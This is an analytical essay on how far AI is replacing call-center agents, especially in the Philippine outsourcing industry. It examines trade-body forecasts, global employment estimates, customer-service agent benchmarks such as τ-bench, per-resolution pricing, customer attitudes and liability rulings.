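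Apollo's Slok (2026) wrote that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, "you would expect to see it first in the Philippines and India". Employment in the Philippines is a fair test of the claim that AI will soon make call centers unnecessary, but a weaker test of whether AI reduces the need for agents. Low wages make Filipino agents harder for AI to undercut, and the country gains work whenever an American company moves its contact center there. Employment in the Philippines could rise while the worldwide number of agents falls.

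### The 2022 targets

The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, the industry's trade body, presented its plan on September 28, 2022. It set targets of $59 billion in revenue and 2.5 million workers for 2028, as reported in *IT-BPM sector eyes $59-B revenue, 2.5M workforce in 2028* (Crismundo, 2022). The underlying annual growth rates were 8.5% for jobs and 10.4% for revenue (BusinessMirror, 2022). The plan would create 1.1 million jobs, and the association's chairman called the goal "clearly within reach".

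The plan did predict that software would take over many routine tasks and free workers for more valuable ones. The industry also hoped for growth in newer services, including content moderation, which later shrank quickly at Teleperformance.

The forecast of 2.5 million jobs and $59 billion in revenue came from the "aggressive" scenario, the most optimistic of the plan's three. The baseline scenario had 2.1 million jobs and $48.4 billion, and the "constrained" scenario had 1.8 million jobs and $38.5 billion. News reports on the later revision rarely mention these two scenarios.

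By the end of 2025, halfway through the plan's six years, the industry had about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue. Steady growth from the plan's 2022 estimates to its 2028 baseline would have produced about 1.8 million jobs and $39 billion by the end of 2025. The industry was therefore slightly ahead of its baseline but behind its target.

### The July 2026 revision

The association's president, Jack Madrid, announced the new range on July 14, 2026. It runs from 1.85 million to 2.14 million jobs and from $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in revenue, according to *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026).

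The growth each forecast requires from 2025 to 2028 follows from a simple formula:

g = (J₂₀₂₈ / J₂₀₂₅)^(1/3) − 1

J is the number of jobs in each year, and the exponent converts the three-year change to an annual rate. For the old target, (2.5 / 1.9)^(1/3) − 1 is 9.6% a year. The table uses the same formula for each scenario and for revenue.

| Scenario for 2028 | Jobs | Job growth per year from 2025 | Revenue | Revenue growth per year from 2025 |
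|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 plan, aggressive | 2.5 million | 9.6% | $58.9 billion | 13.8% |
| 2022 plan, baseline | 2.1 million | 3.4% | $48.4 billion | 6.6% |
| 2022 plan, constrained | 1.8 million | −1.8% | $38.5 billion | −1.3% |
| 2026 revision, high | 2.14 million | 4.0% | $50.5 billion | 8.1% |
| 2026 revision, low | 1.85 million | −0.9% | $43.3 billion | 2.7% |

The high end of the new range is a little above the old baseline, and the low end is above the old worst case. The middle of the new range has about 5% fewer jobs and 3% less revenue than the old baseline, a modest downgrade for a forecast made before ChatGPT.

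JC Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, reached a similar view in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). He noted that 4% a year is close to the 3.7% growth reported for 2025, and concluded that the downgrade partly corrected ambitious expectations. The downgrade alone did not show that AI had caused a shock to employment.

Madrid gave several reasons for the change. AI was one, but clients were also taking longer to decide where to invest, partly because of geopolitics, and competition had grown from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica. Zapanta's *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* quotes him as saying of AI that "we have not really seen it scale yet". He added that AI had affected some entry-level jobs in trials, but that the association's members reported moving those workers to other roles. He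 cited policies that might discourage investors, the depth of the talent pool, infrastructure and the difficulty of doing business as reasons for the low scenario. Punongbayan also cites American proposals to discourage offshoring, which could delay expansion even before they become law.

The numbers also suggest that AI was not the main reason for the revision, because the association cut its job and revenue forecasts in almost exactly the same proportion. Revenue per worker was about $21,000 in 2025. The 2022 target implied about $23,600 in 2028, and the new range implies $23,400 at the low end and $23,600 at the high end. If the association had come to believe that AI would let outsourcers earn the same money with fewer people, its forecast revenue per worker should have gone up.

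Another possible reading is that AI lets each worker handle more contacts while clients demand lower prices, so revenue per worker stays the same and total revenue grows more slowly. Singh had described this problem at Teleperformance. The association's published totals don't distinguish lower prices from fewer contracts.

The yearly forecasts don't fit either end of the 2028 range. The association expects 1.96 million workers in 2026 and 1.99 million in 2027, so the industry would have to grow 7.5% in 2028 to reach 2.14 million, or lose 7% of its workers to end at 1.85 million. The yearly forecasts suggest about 2 million workers in 2028, the middle of the range, with almost no growth by then.

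By September the association was again emphasizing the optimistic end of its forecast. Desiderio (2026), in *IT-BPM industry sees revenue exceeding $50 billion by 2028*, reported that the association was confident of passing $50 billion, which happens only in the high scenario. At the same summit, it said that in the low scenario revenue would grow while employment declined slightly, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Madrid was already leaving by then to join the speech AI company Sanas, as Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP appoints Celeste Ilagan as first woman president* (2026) had reported in August.

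Growth without new jobs is still mostly a forecast. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* compares revenue and job growth by year. In 2023, revenue grew 9.2% and jobs grew 8.2%. The gap had narrowed by 2025, when revenue grew 5% and jobs grew 4.4%. The association's 2026 forecast of 5.3% revenue growth and 3.6% job growth is the first in this series with a clearly wider gap. Companies are also still opening sites. Concentrix, for example, plans one in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

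### "Minimal need" and "totally gone"

Other forecasters were far bolder than the association. K Krithivasan, head of the Indian technology and outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that AI might soon leave "minimal need" for call centers in Asia, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Set To Replace Millions Of Customer Service Jobs By 2029* (2025).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further at a Federal Reserve banking conference in July 2025. He said that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and singled out customer support. He described the change as if it had already happened, saying "Now you call one of these things and AI answers," according to a news report reproduced in News Sniffer's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*.

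Altman's statement was wrong as a description of 2025. Contact centers and related services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers that year and reached 1.68 million, according to their own association's count, reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026). The US still had about 2.6 million customer service representatives. Nobody can show that the statement has failed as a forecast, because it had no date. Krithivasan's "soon" is only slightly easier to check, but two years later the need for call centers in Asia was far from minimal.

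In May 2026 Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, presents this as a reversal of the claim about customer support. According to the fuller account in Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), Altman had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs in general by then. He did not mention customer support in the remarks Reuters reported, and he said that the risk he had warned about might still happen.

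Altman said he had been mistaken because people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his messages for a while, then gone back to answering some of them himself. His experience is little evidence of what a customer wants when seeking a refund for a late parcel. The interview took place at a conference run by Commonwealth Bank, two months before the bank's offshore job cuts became public.

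### Does cheaper service create more jobs?

Slok attributes the Philippine growth to companies buying more contacts when AI makes them cheaper, which is a version of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

According to the staffing formula, if agents using AI resolve a fraction g more problems per hour and the volume of contacts grows by a fraction v, the number of agents changes by a factor of (1 + v) / (1 + g). Jobs increase only if v is larger than g.

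In the field study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, g was 15%, so each contact took 13% less of an agent's time. Labor is around 65% of a center's costs, so the cost of a contact would fall by about 8.5%, excluding the cost of the software. The number of agents would rise only if a price cut of that size increased contacts by more than 15%, which requires a price elasticity of demand above about 1.6.

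Demand may respond that strongly in some parts of the business. A company could offer phone support to customers who could previously only email, or make more sales calls. But most people contact a company because something has gone wrong, such as a late parcel, and cheaper agents don't make those problems more common.

The timing in the Philippines doesn't fit the theory well either. The industry's employment grew by about 4.6% a year between 2016 and 2021, before language models could have affected it. Growth then reached 8.2% in 2023 and fell back to around 4% by 2025. If AI were driving growth, growth should have sped up as AI tools became better and more common.

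Rogelberg reports that, by Slok's figures, call center employment nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. The association's figures, which cover the whole outsourcing industry, show a 65% increase, from 1.15 million to 1.9 million.

Offshoring is a simpler explanation for the Philippine growth. The official US count of customer service representatives fell by 284,000 between 2022 and 2025, while employment in the contact center segment of the Philippine industry rose by about 280,000, from roughly 1.4 million. The figures match so closely partly by chance, because the 1.4 million is a rounded estimate and not every lost American job went to the Philippines. Still, work moving between the two countries could account for all of the Philippine growth without any new demand.

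AI may be helping that work move. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson found that automatic translation of eBay listings had raised exports by 17.5%, and Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that something similar may now be happening with labor. If so, AI would be adding jobs in the Philippines, as Slok believes, but agents elsewhere would be losing them.

Broader evidence for Slok's view comes from the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages have grown faster in the roughly 100 American occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But an average can hide large differences between occupations, and the number of customer service representatives fell while the average rose.

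In August 2026 Slok put unemployment near 5% in the Philippines and 6% in India, both well below their 2021 levels. This is weak evidence about call centers. The Philippines has a labor force of roughly 50 million, so if outsourcing lost 5% of its jobs and none of those workers found another, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. The comparison also starts during the pandemic. And the Philippine rate had recently risen, from about 4% in March 2026 according to the figures Rogelberg took from Slok that spring. The increase could easily be seasonal, but the figures don't show a continuing decline.

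### Growth in Manila, decline worldwide

By contrast, Revelio Labs estimates that worldwide call center employment has fallen 5.3% since December 2023. The fall began in high-income countries, and the latest of the eight quarterly declines was the steepest.

Its results for middle-income countries fit Slok's account less well. Before ChatGPT, the number of call center workers in those countries rose and fell with other office and administrative jobs. Afterward, call center employment stalled or declined while other white-collar employment kept growing. That comparison is more informative than a national total, because a weak economy or high interest rates should have slowed other office jobs too. It still doesn't isolate the effect of AI, since call centers had boomed during the pandemic and may have had further to fall.

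Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a call center worker. The 1.9 million in the Philippines includes programmers, animators, medical claims processors and staff at multinational companies' own service centers. Even the 1.68 million in the "contact center and business process" segment includes people who do accounting or payroll for foreign clients. The 2022 plan must also count some workers twice, because its segments add up to more than its industry total. If a third of the 1.62 million people in the segment at the start of 2025 did back-office work, 11% growth in their number would account for all 60,000 new jobs, with no change in the number of agents.

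The two sources also cover different places. If the Philippines has a tenth of the world's agents and their number had grown by 10% since the end of 2023, a worldwide decline of 5.3% would require a 7% fall in the rest of the world. That difference would be unsurprising if companies are moving work to the Philippines while also automating it.

The counting methods also differ. The Philippine figures come from a trade body that wants to attract investors and government support, and it reports full-time equivalents once a year. Revelio estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles. Many agents have no such profile or don't update it when they leave, so firms that use this data have to correct for the gaps with models. A 5.3% fall over more than two years is small enough for errors in the correction to matter, though eight consecutive declines are unlikely to be chance.

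The Philippine count may also miss some losses. Nearshore Americas reports that companies there rarely announce layoffs and instead place workers on "floating status", an unpaid suspension of up to six months. Dozens of former employees of the American outsourcer TTEC filed a complaint saying they lost their jobs after Verizon ended its contract. TTEC has allegedly put at least 1,500 agents on floating status, and Wipro, an Indian company, did the same to about 400 people in Cebu. If employers still report these workers as staff, the official growth figure is too high. But the known cases are about 0.1% of the workforce, and it would take 60,000 such workers to cancel the contact center segment's growth in 2025.

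The most important difference between the two sources may be the periods they cover. The last actual count for the Philippines is from the end of 2025, and the 1.96 million for 2026 is a forecast. Revelio's data run into 2026, when the worldwide decline was steepest. If the decline has reached the Philippines, the association's figures won't show it until 2027.

### Jobs that will never exist

The analyst firm Cavell expects AI to slow the growth of contact center employment but not stop it. Sellers reports its estimate that the number of agents worldwide will rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, or 2.4% a year, while automation prevents the creation of another 1.9 million jobs. The 2029 total would therefore be about 10% below the 18.7 million agents expected without AI.

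The forecast depends heavily on how fast employment would grow without AI. Cavell's figures imply 5.1% a year, but McKinsey found that contacts with human agents had grown by 2% a year since 2010. If employment without AI also grew by 2% a year, there would be 16.6 million agents in 2029. Subtracting the same 1.9 million for AI leaves 14.7 million, 4% fewer than in 2025. Employment could therefore rise or fall with the same effect from AI, and Revelio's eight quarters of falling employment make the slower growth rate look more realistic.

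Cavell's starting figure of 15.3 million is 1.7 million below Gartner's 2022 estimate of 17 million. The gap probably reflects different definitions more than lost jobs, but it is nearly as large as the effect Cavell forecasts.

If the outsourcing industry creates fewer jobs than forecast, Filipinos looking for their first job would be the most affected. The 2022 target meant about 180,000 new positions a year, enough for roughly one in five of the country's graduates. The high scenario of the 2026 revision adds about 80,000 a year, enough for one in ten, and the low scenario adds none. Attrition will still create many openings, but some will go to agents who have just left another outsourcer.

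Call center work also leads to better jobs less often than the industry's promises of "higher-value" services suggest. Revelio finds that only 10.8% of call center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

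## What set the speed of deployment: reliability, cost, customers and law

Commonwealth Bank was replacing offshore chat workers with AI at around the time Philippine contact centers were adding 60,000 people, although the bank and the centers' clients could buy much the same language models. How quickly a company used them depended on whether the software was reliable, whether it cost less than agents, whether customers would tolerate it, and what the law required. Some of these constraints have loosened a great deal since 2023.

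### Reliability: the τ-bench tests

The best-known tests of AI assistants in customer service are the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family from Sierra, a company that sells such assistants. In the original version, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer with private instructions, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair for the cheapest version. The AI assistant gets the shop's rules and a set of functions for looking up and changing orders. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the shop's database matches the only correct result and that the assistant gave the customer the figures they wanted, so a friendly conversation with a wrong refund scores zero.

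In June 2024 the best of the twelve models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules on baggage and cancellations. Given eight attempts at each retail task, it succeeded every time on fewer than 25% of them.

They call this measure pass^k, the chance that k separate tries at the same task all succeed. If an assistant solves a task in c of n tries, the estimate for that task is

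C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n. The score is the average over all tasks. An assistant that solves a task in six of eight tries has a 75% success rate on it, but the chance that two tries picked at random both succeeded is 15/28, or 54%.

Repeated tries show how predictable an assistant's failures are. An assistant that always solves the same 61% of tasks would fail customers as often as one with a 61% chance of solving any task on each try. But a company could find out which requests the first assistant gets wrong and send those to human agents, while it would have to check every conversation the second one had. If a task counted only when solved on all eight of eight tries, the first would score 61% and the second 2%. GPT-4o was somewhere in between, so many of its failures were hard to predict.

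Yao and colleagues also examined 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o failed. In just over half, it passed wrong details to a function or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter, it broke or misunderstood a rule, and in most of the rest it did only part of what the customer had asked. When the researchers removed the rulebook, its retail score barely fell, but its airline score dropped from 33% to 11%. Common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it solved, but real companies have many rules that common sense doesn't supply.

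### Reliability in late 2026

Leading models now complete most of the written tasks. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese and repaired the roughly 10% of airline and retail tasks that had no fair solution. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 91% of the airline tasks, 85% of the retail tasks and 99% of the telecom tasks, in which the assistant must talk customers through fixing their own phones. These are averages over three tries, so the share of tasks it solved every time must be lower. Stronger models have come out since.

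Yano and colleagues also found that the usual scoring left out some failed conversations, which greatly inflated weak models' scores. One small model scored 93% on the airline tasks, but only 29% once the researchers counted those failures. A company that chose a cheap model based on published scores could have been badly misled.

Models still fail often on harder tests. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a fictional bank with 698 internal documents. The average task depends on 18.6 of them and takes about nine and a half function calls, some to functions that only the documents mention. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks on one try, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four tries. Even when models were given exactly the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, so finding the documents was just part of the difficulty. Scores have risen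 quickly, though. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a separate run of the test by a company that evaluates models, three models score just above 50%, led by Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%.

AI systems handle phone calls less reliably than chats. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that talk to the customer on the retail, airline and telecom tasks. The systems completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions, compared with 85% for a strong model working in text. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the most common problem was identifying the caller. If the software mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't open the account, and the rest of the task fails.

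*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 voice systems on calls to an electricity company. The best completed 45% of calls and the worst 17%. A television playing in the background cut the average completion rate from 39% to 9%. The researchers work for Veris AI, which ran the calls on its own platform, and they chose difficult calls with two to four requests each. Their trial system had solved 84% of single-request cases. The results are therefore a poor guide to simple calls but a better guide to the calls that human agents still handle.

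The simulated callers believed that 2,072 of the calls had achieved what they wanted, but 54% of those calls had failed. For example, a caller hears that a payment was recorded but can't see that the system recorded the wrong amount. This is a good reason to be wary of the equal satisfaction scores that Klarna and Salesforce reported. If customers rate a chat as soon as it ends, some will give a high score before they notice a mistake.

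Human agents would also fail some of the tasks in these tests, so a company doesn't need a model that scores 100%. *Lost in Simulation*, a January 2026 paper that used τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from average success. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 several times on the same tasks, reworded the instructions and made some of the functions fail. Reliability improved only a little over those two years, although the gains on τ-bench were moderate. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

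Rabanser and colleagues point out that software that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable on its own. This fits the order in which the technology reached contact centers. An agent-assist tool built on GPT-3 raised output by 15% in 2020 and 2021, because agents could ignore its bad suggestions. Klarna's AI assistant, which had no agent screening its replies, came three years later and used a much better model.

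Reliability no longer prevents companies from automating routine written requests. It still strongly limits the automation of most phone calls and of requests that depend on long internal rules. Phone calls matter a lot for jobs because chat was only about 5% of Teleperformance's business in early 2024.

### Cost: $0.99 against an offshore agent

Many vendors charge per resolution, roughly a contact that the AI assistant finishes by itself. CostBench's *All Intercom Fin Plans & Pricing* lists Fin, one of the most widely used assistants, at $0.99 per resolution in August 2026, with no charge for unresolved conversations. Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* reports that Fin originally cost $1.90, that most of the market charges $0.99 to $1.50, and that a resolution by a human costs roughly $10 to $15.

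That human price is plausible for an American agent on a long contact, but an offshore agent costs much less. The table gives estimates of the cost of one contact, based on Rogelberg's monthly pay figures for the US and the Philippines. The estimates assume that pay makes up 65% of a center's costs and that an agent spends 100 hours a month on contacts.

| | Monthly pay | Six-minute contact | Fifteen-minute contact |
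|---|---|---|---|
| American agent, average | $2,866 | $4.41 | $11.02 |
| Filipino agent, top of the range | $1,948 | $3.00 | $7.49 |
| Filipino agent, bottom of the range | $243 | $0.37 | $0.93 |

Fin is far cheaper than the American agent in both columns, but the lowest-paid Filipino agent costs less than $0.99 even for a fifteen-minute contact. An outsourcer's profit would add to the human figures.

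Failed attempts make automation more expensive than its price suggests. If the AI assistant costs p per attempt, finishes a share r of the contacts it tries and makes the others take a fraction d longer for the agent who takes over, then the average cost of a contact is

p + (1 − r)(1 + d)h

where h is what the contact would have cost with an agent from the start. In the Alibaba trial by Wang and colleagues, d was 19% when the AI assistant couldn't solve the problem. With a d that high, an assistant that finished fewer than 16% of its contacts would raise costs even if it were free.

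Salesforce, which bought Fin's maker in September 2026, says that Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average. At $0.99 per resolution, Fin costs an average of 75 cents per attempt. If an agent costs $1 per contact, the average cost with Fin is $1.04, so the company saves nothing. If an agent costs $4.41, the average is $2.01, a saving of more than half. The 76% is the vendor's own figure, and the definition of a resolution is generous. My AskAI, a competitor, explains in *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* that the $0.99 also covers some conversations that Fin hands to a person after following a set procedure.

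CostBench puts the median Fin contract at $719 a year. If all of that went on resolutions, it would pay for 726 of them. At six minutes each, they would take a human agent 73 hours, or about two weeks of work. A company like that counts as an adopter in surveys, but the AI saves too little work to eliminate a job.

In January 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that generative AI would cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, above the cost of many offshore agents who serve consumers. Gartner expects data centers to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop selling below cost, and companies to use AI for complicated requests that require more computing and better-paid staff. For a six-minute contact, AI at $3 would still cost less than an American agent, but at least as much as the best-paid Filipino agent in the table.

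Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, answering questions on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The three best voice systems in the tests by Meyer and colleagues cost about 20 cents a call, excluding phone charges. If their cost followed Epoch's trend, a call of the same quality would cost under two cents after one year.

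Epoch's and Gartner's figures can be reconciled because only Epoch holds quality fixed. Companies may keep buying the newest models for harder contacts, as Gartner expects, and the cost of paying people to connect the software to old databases won't fall by a factor of 13. But the alternative to a $3 resolution of a difficult request is a long human contact, which can cost $7 or more even in the Philippines. Gartner's forecast looks too high for simple requests. Fin's price is already well above what the computing appears to cost, so competing vendors have room to cut prices.

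Cost does little to slow deployment where agents earn American or European wages. It matters more offshore, which may be part of the reason Philippine employment kept growing. Even there it doesn't always prevent automation, since Commonwealth Bank automated work that people in South Africa were doing.

### What customers will accept

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 business customers and consumers in February and March 2026, half said that contacting a company is easier when it uses generative AI, and 87% said it is essential that such companies offer a way to reach a human agent. Customers unwilling to use AI at all most often said that the option of switching to a person might change their minds.

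The 87% who want the option of reaching a human may not all use it, so the figure limits automation less than it seems to. Klarna promised access to a human from the beginning, and its assistant still handled two thirds of chats. A company that offers a human to everyone needs only enough agents for the customers who ask, who could be a small share if the assistant works. The survey does rule out having no agents at all, which few forecasters disputed.

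How a company offers the choice matters more. Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst who presented the survey, said that customers who go through several failed AI attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the AI again. But Alibaba rolled out its assistant despite lower customer ratings, and Klarna kept its own after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. People rarely change banks over one bad chat, and unhappy customers limit automation only when they leave, complain or contact the company again.

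Customers are also using AI that companies don't control. For their latest service problem, they were about three times as likely to have used a general tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as the company's own chatbot. Some of those problems will never reach a contact center, which lowers contact volume without the company buying anything. The rest arrive after the customer has tried the easy answers, so they should take agents longer. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% have had it complete a task for them, and among business customers 74% have. If these tools start contacting companies on their users' behalf, volume could rise instead, because complaining would take almost no effort.

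### Liability and the right to a human

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that passengers could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterward. Air Canada's policy didn't allow that, and the airline refused the claim. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

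The Air Canada award was tiny and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the principle applies widely because companies were already responsible for what their websites and agents told customers. With AI, one mistake can reach many more conversations. If one conversation in a thousand led to a payout of $500, roughly the Air Canada award in US dollars, the cost would average 50 cents a conversation, about half of Fin's price. At one in a hundred it would be $5, more than an American agent costs for a six-minute contact. Most customers never make a claim, so the actual cost is much lower. Still, the wrong charges and refunds that Rabanser and colleagues found do cost money, so a cautious bank or airline has a reason to let an assistant answer questions long before it lets one approve refunds.

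Rules that guarantee access to a human would affect staffing more directly. Fisher (2024), in *Gartner Warns Against Using AI to Replace Human Agents*, reported Gartner's prediction that the EU might add "the right to talk to a human" to its consumer law within three years. The EU had already adopted a narrower version in a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026. It lets consumers ask for a person when a bank or insurer uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract. In the US, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would protect American agents from both AI and offshoring. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI or with someone abroad, and to transfer them to an agent in the US if they ask.

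In a January 2026 release, Gartner predicted that rules like these would raise the volume of contacts that agents handle by 30% by 2028. Patrick Quinlan, the analyst behind the prediction, expects customers to start asking for a human by default. A 30% increase would be hard to reach through customers leaving AI alone. If AI finishes 10% of contacts, agents already handle the other 90%, so their volume could rise by only 11% even if every customer refused the AI. For a 30% increase to be possible, AI would have to be finishing at least 23% of contacts. If it were finishing 50%, three in ten of the customers it serves would have to leave it. Gartner may also be counting customers who give up on older kinds of self-service, or expecting total volume to grow.

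The law has so far done little to slow automation. Most companies keep some agents anyway, and giving customers a legal right to speak to a human costs little unless many of them use it.

### Forecasts of AI were too low, forecasts of job cuts too high

Gartner's 2023 forecast of 20% to 30% fewer agents by 2026 was several times too high, but most forecasts of AI itself were too low. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached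 $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

Both can be true partly because succeeding once is easier than succeeding every time. Yao and colleagues contrast customer service with programming, where a computer can test each attempt. A model that solves a problem 25% of the time has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries, and a programmer or mathematician who can check the answers can discard the wrong ones. Eight customers with the same request each get one conversation, and the chance that such a model serves all eight correctly is about 1 in 65,000. Progress therefore appears earlier in fields where people can easily check answers than in those where customers act on unchecked ones.

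Benchmarks also leave out much of ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 Epoch AI report, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although they were among the strongest available.

AI revenue can grow without a fall in jobs, because a company can pay for AI and keep its agents, as many have. In Gartner's spring 2026 survey, AI spending on customer service had grown much faster than overall budgets. That spending counts as revenue for the AI industry right away, but any saving in agents comes only after the software works with the company's systems, managers change the schedules, and agents leave or contracts come up for renewal.

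The effect on jobs depends on the product of several shares. Suppose that AI could finish 60% of contacts, a quarter of centers (by size) have deployed it properly, those centers let it try half of the contacts it could finish, and those contacts take 60% as long as the average contact. AI would then remove 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 4.5%, of the work. An estimate based only on what the models can do would be more than ten times larger. These shares are invented, but the result is close to the 3.5% average cut that Gartner's 2026 survey implies.

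### What could speed up deployment suddenly

The same multiplication can also produce a large increase. If the four shares rose to 80%, 60%, 80% and 80%, none would have much more than doubled, but AI would remove 31% of the work, nearly seven times as much as before. The increase could come quickly if the shares rise together, and they probably would, since a better model can finish more contacts and handle longer ones, and more managers may choose to use it.

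Companies do much of the slow work only once. Connecting an assistant to the order database and documenting the unwritten rules that agents follow can take years, but the company can then replace the underlying model much faster. Salesforce says that more than 30,000 companies use Fin's platform. An improvement to its models could reach all of them within weeks, without a new project at each company. The electric motors in Krugman's comparison could not be upgraded this way, because a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it.

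Improvements in reliability on each request matter more when customers ask for several things. In the tests by Meyer and colleagues, AI systems completed 56% of calls with two requests, 35% with three and 24% with four, roughly what one would expect if they got each request right 70% to 75% of the time. At 95% per request, they would complete about 81% of calls with four requests, more than triple the share in the tests. This is only a rough guide, because the three groups of calls also differed in other ways.

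Such a change would matter most for phone calls. Barres, one of the researchers behind τ-Voice, wrote in May 2026 that in about eight months voice systems had closed most of their gap with simpler text models, which answer without first working through the problem. Those text models had scored about 54% on the same tasks. Voice systems still performed much worse in noisy conditions. If voice systems reached the 85% that a stronger model scored in text, companies could automate many of the calls they now send to outsourcers.

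Once the software is ready, a hiring freeze would let a center reduce its number of agents quickly without layoffs. For years, companies employed more agents than they would have needed if they had made full use of AI, partly because they had to complete many steps first. Centers that have completed those steps no longer face that delay.
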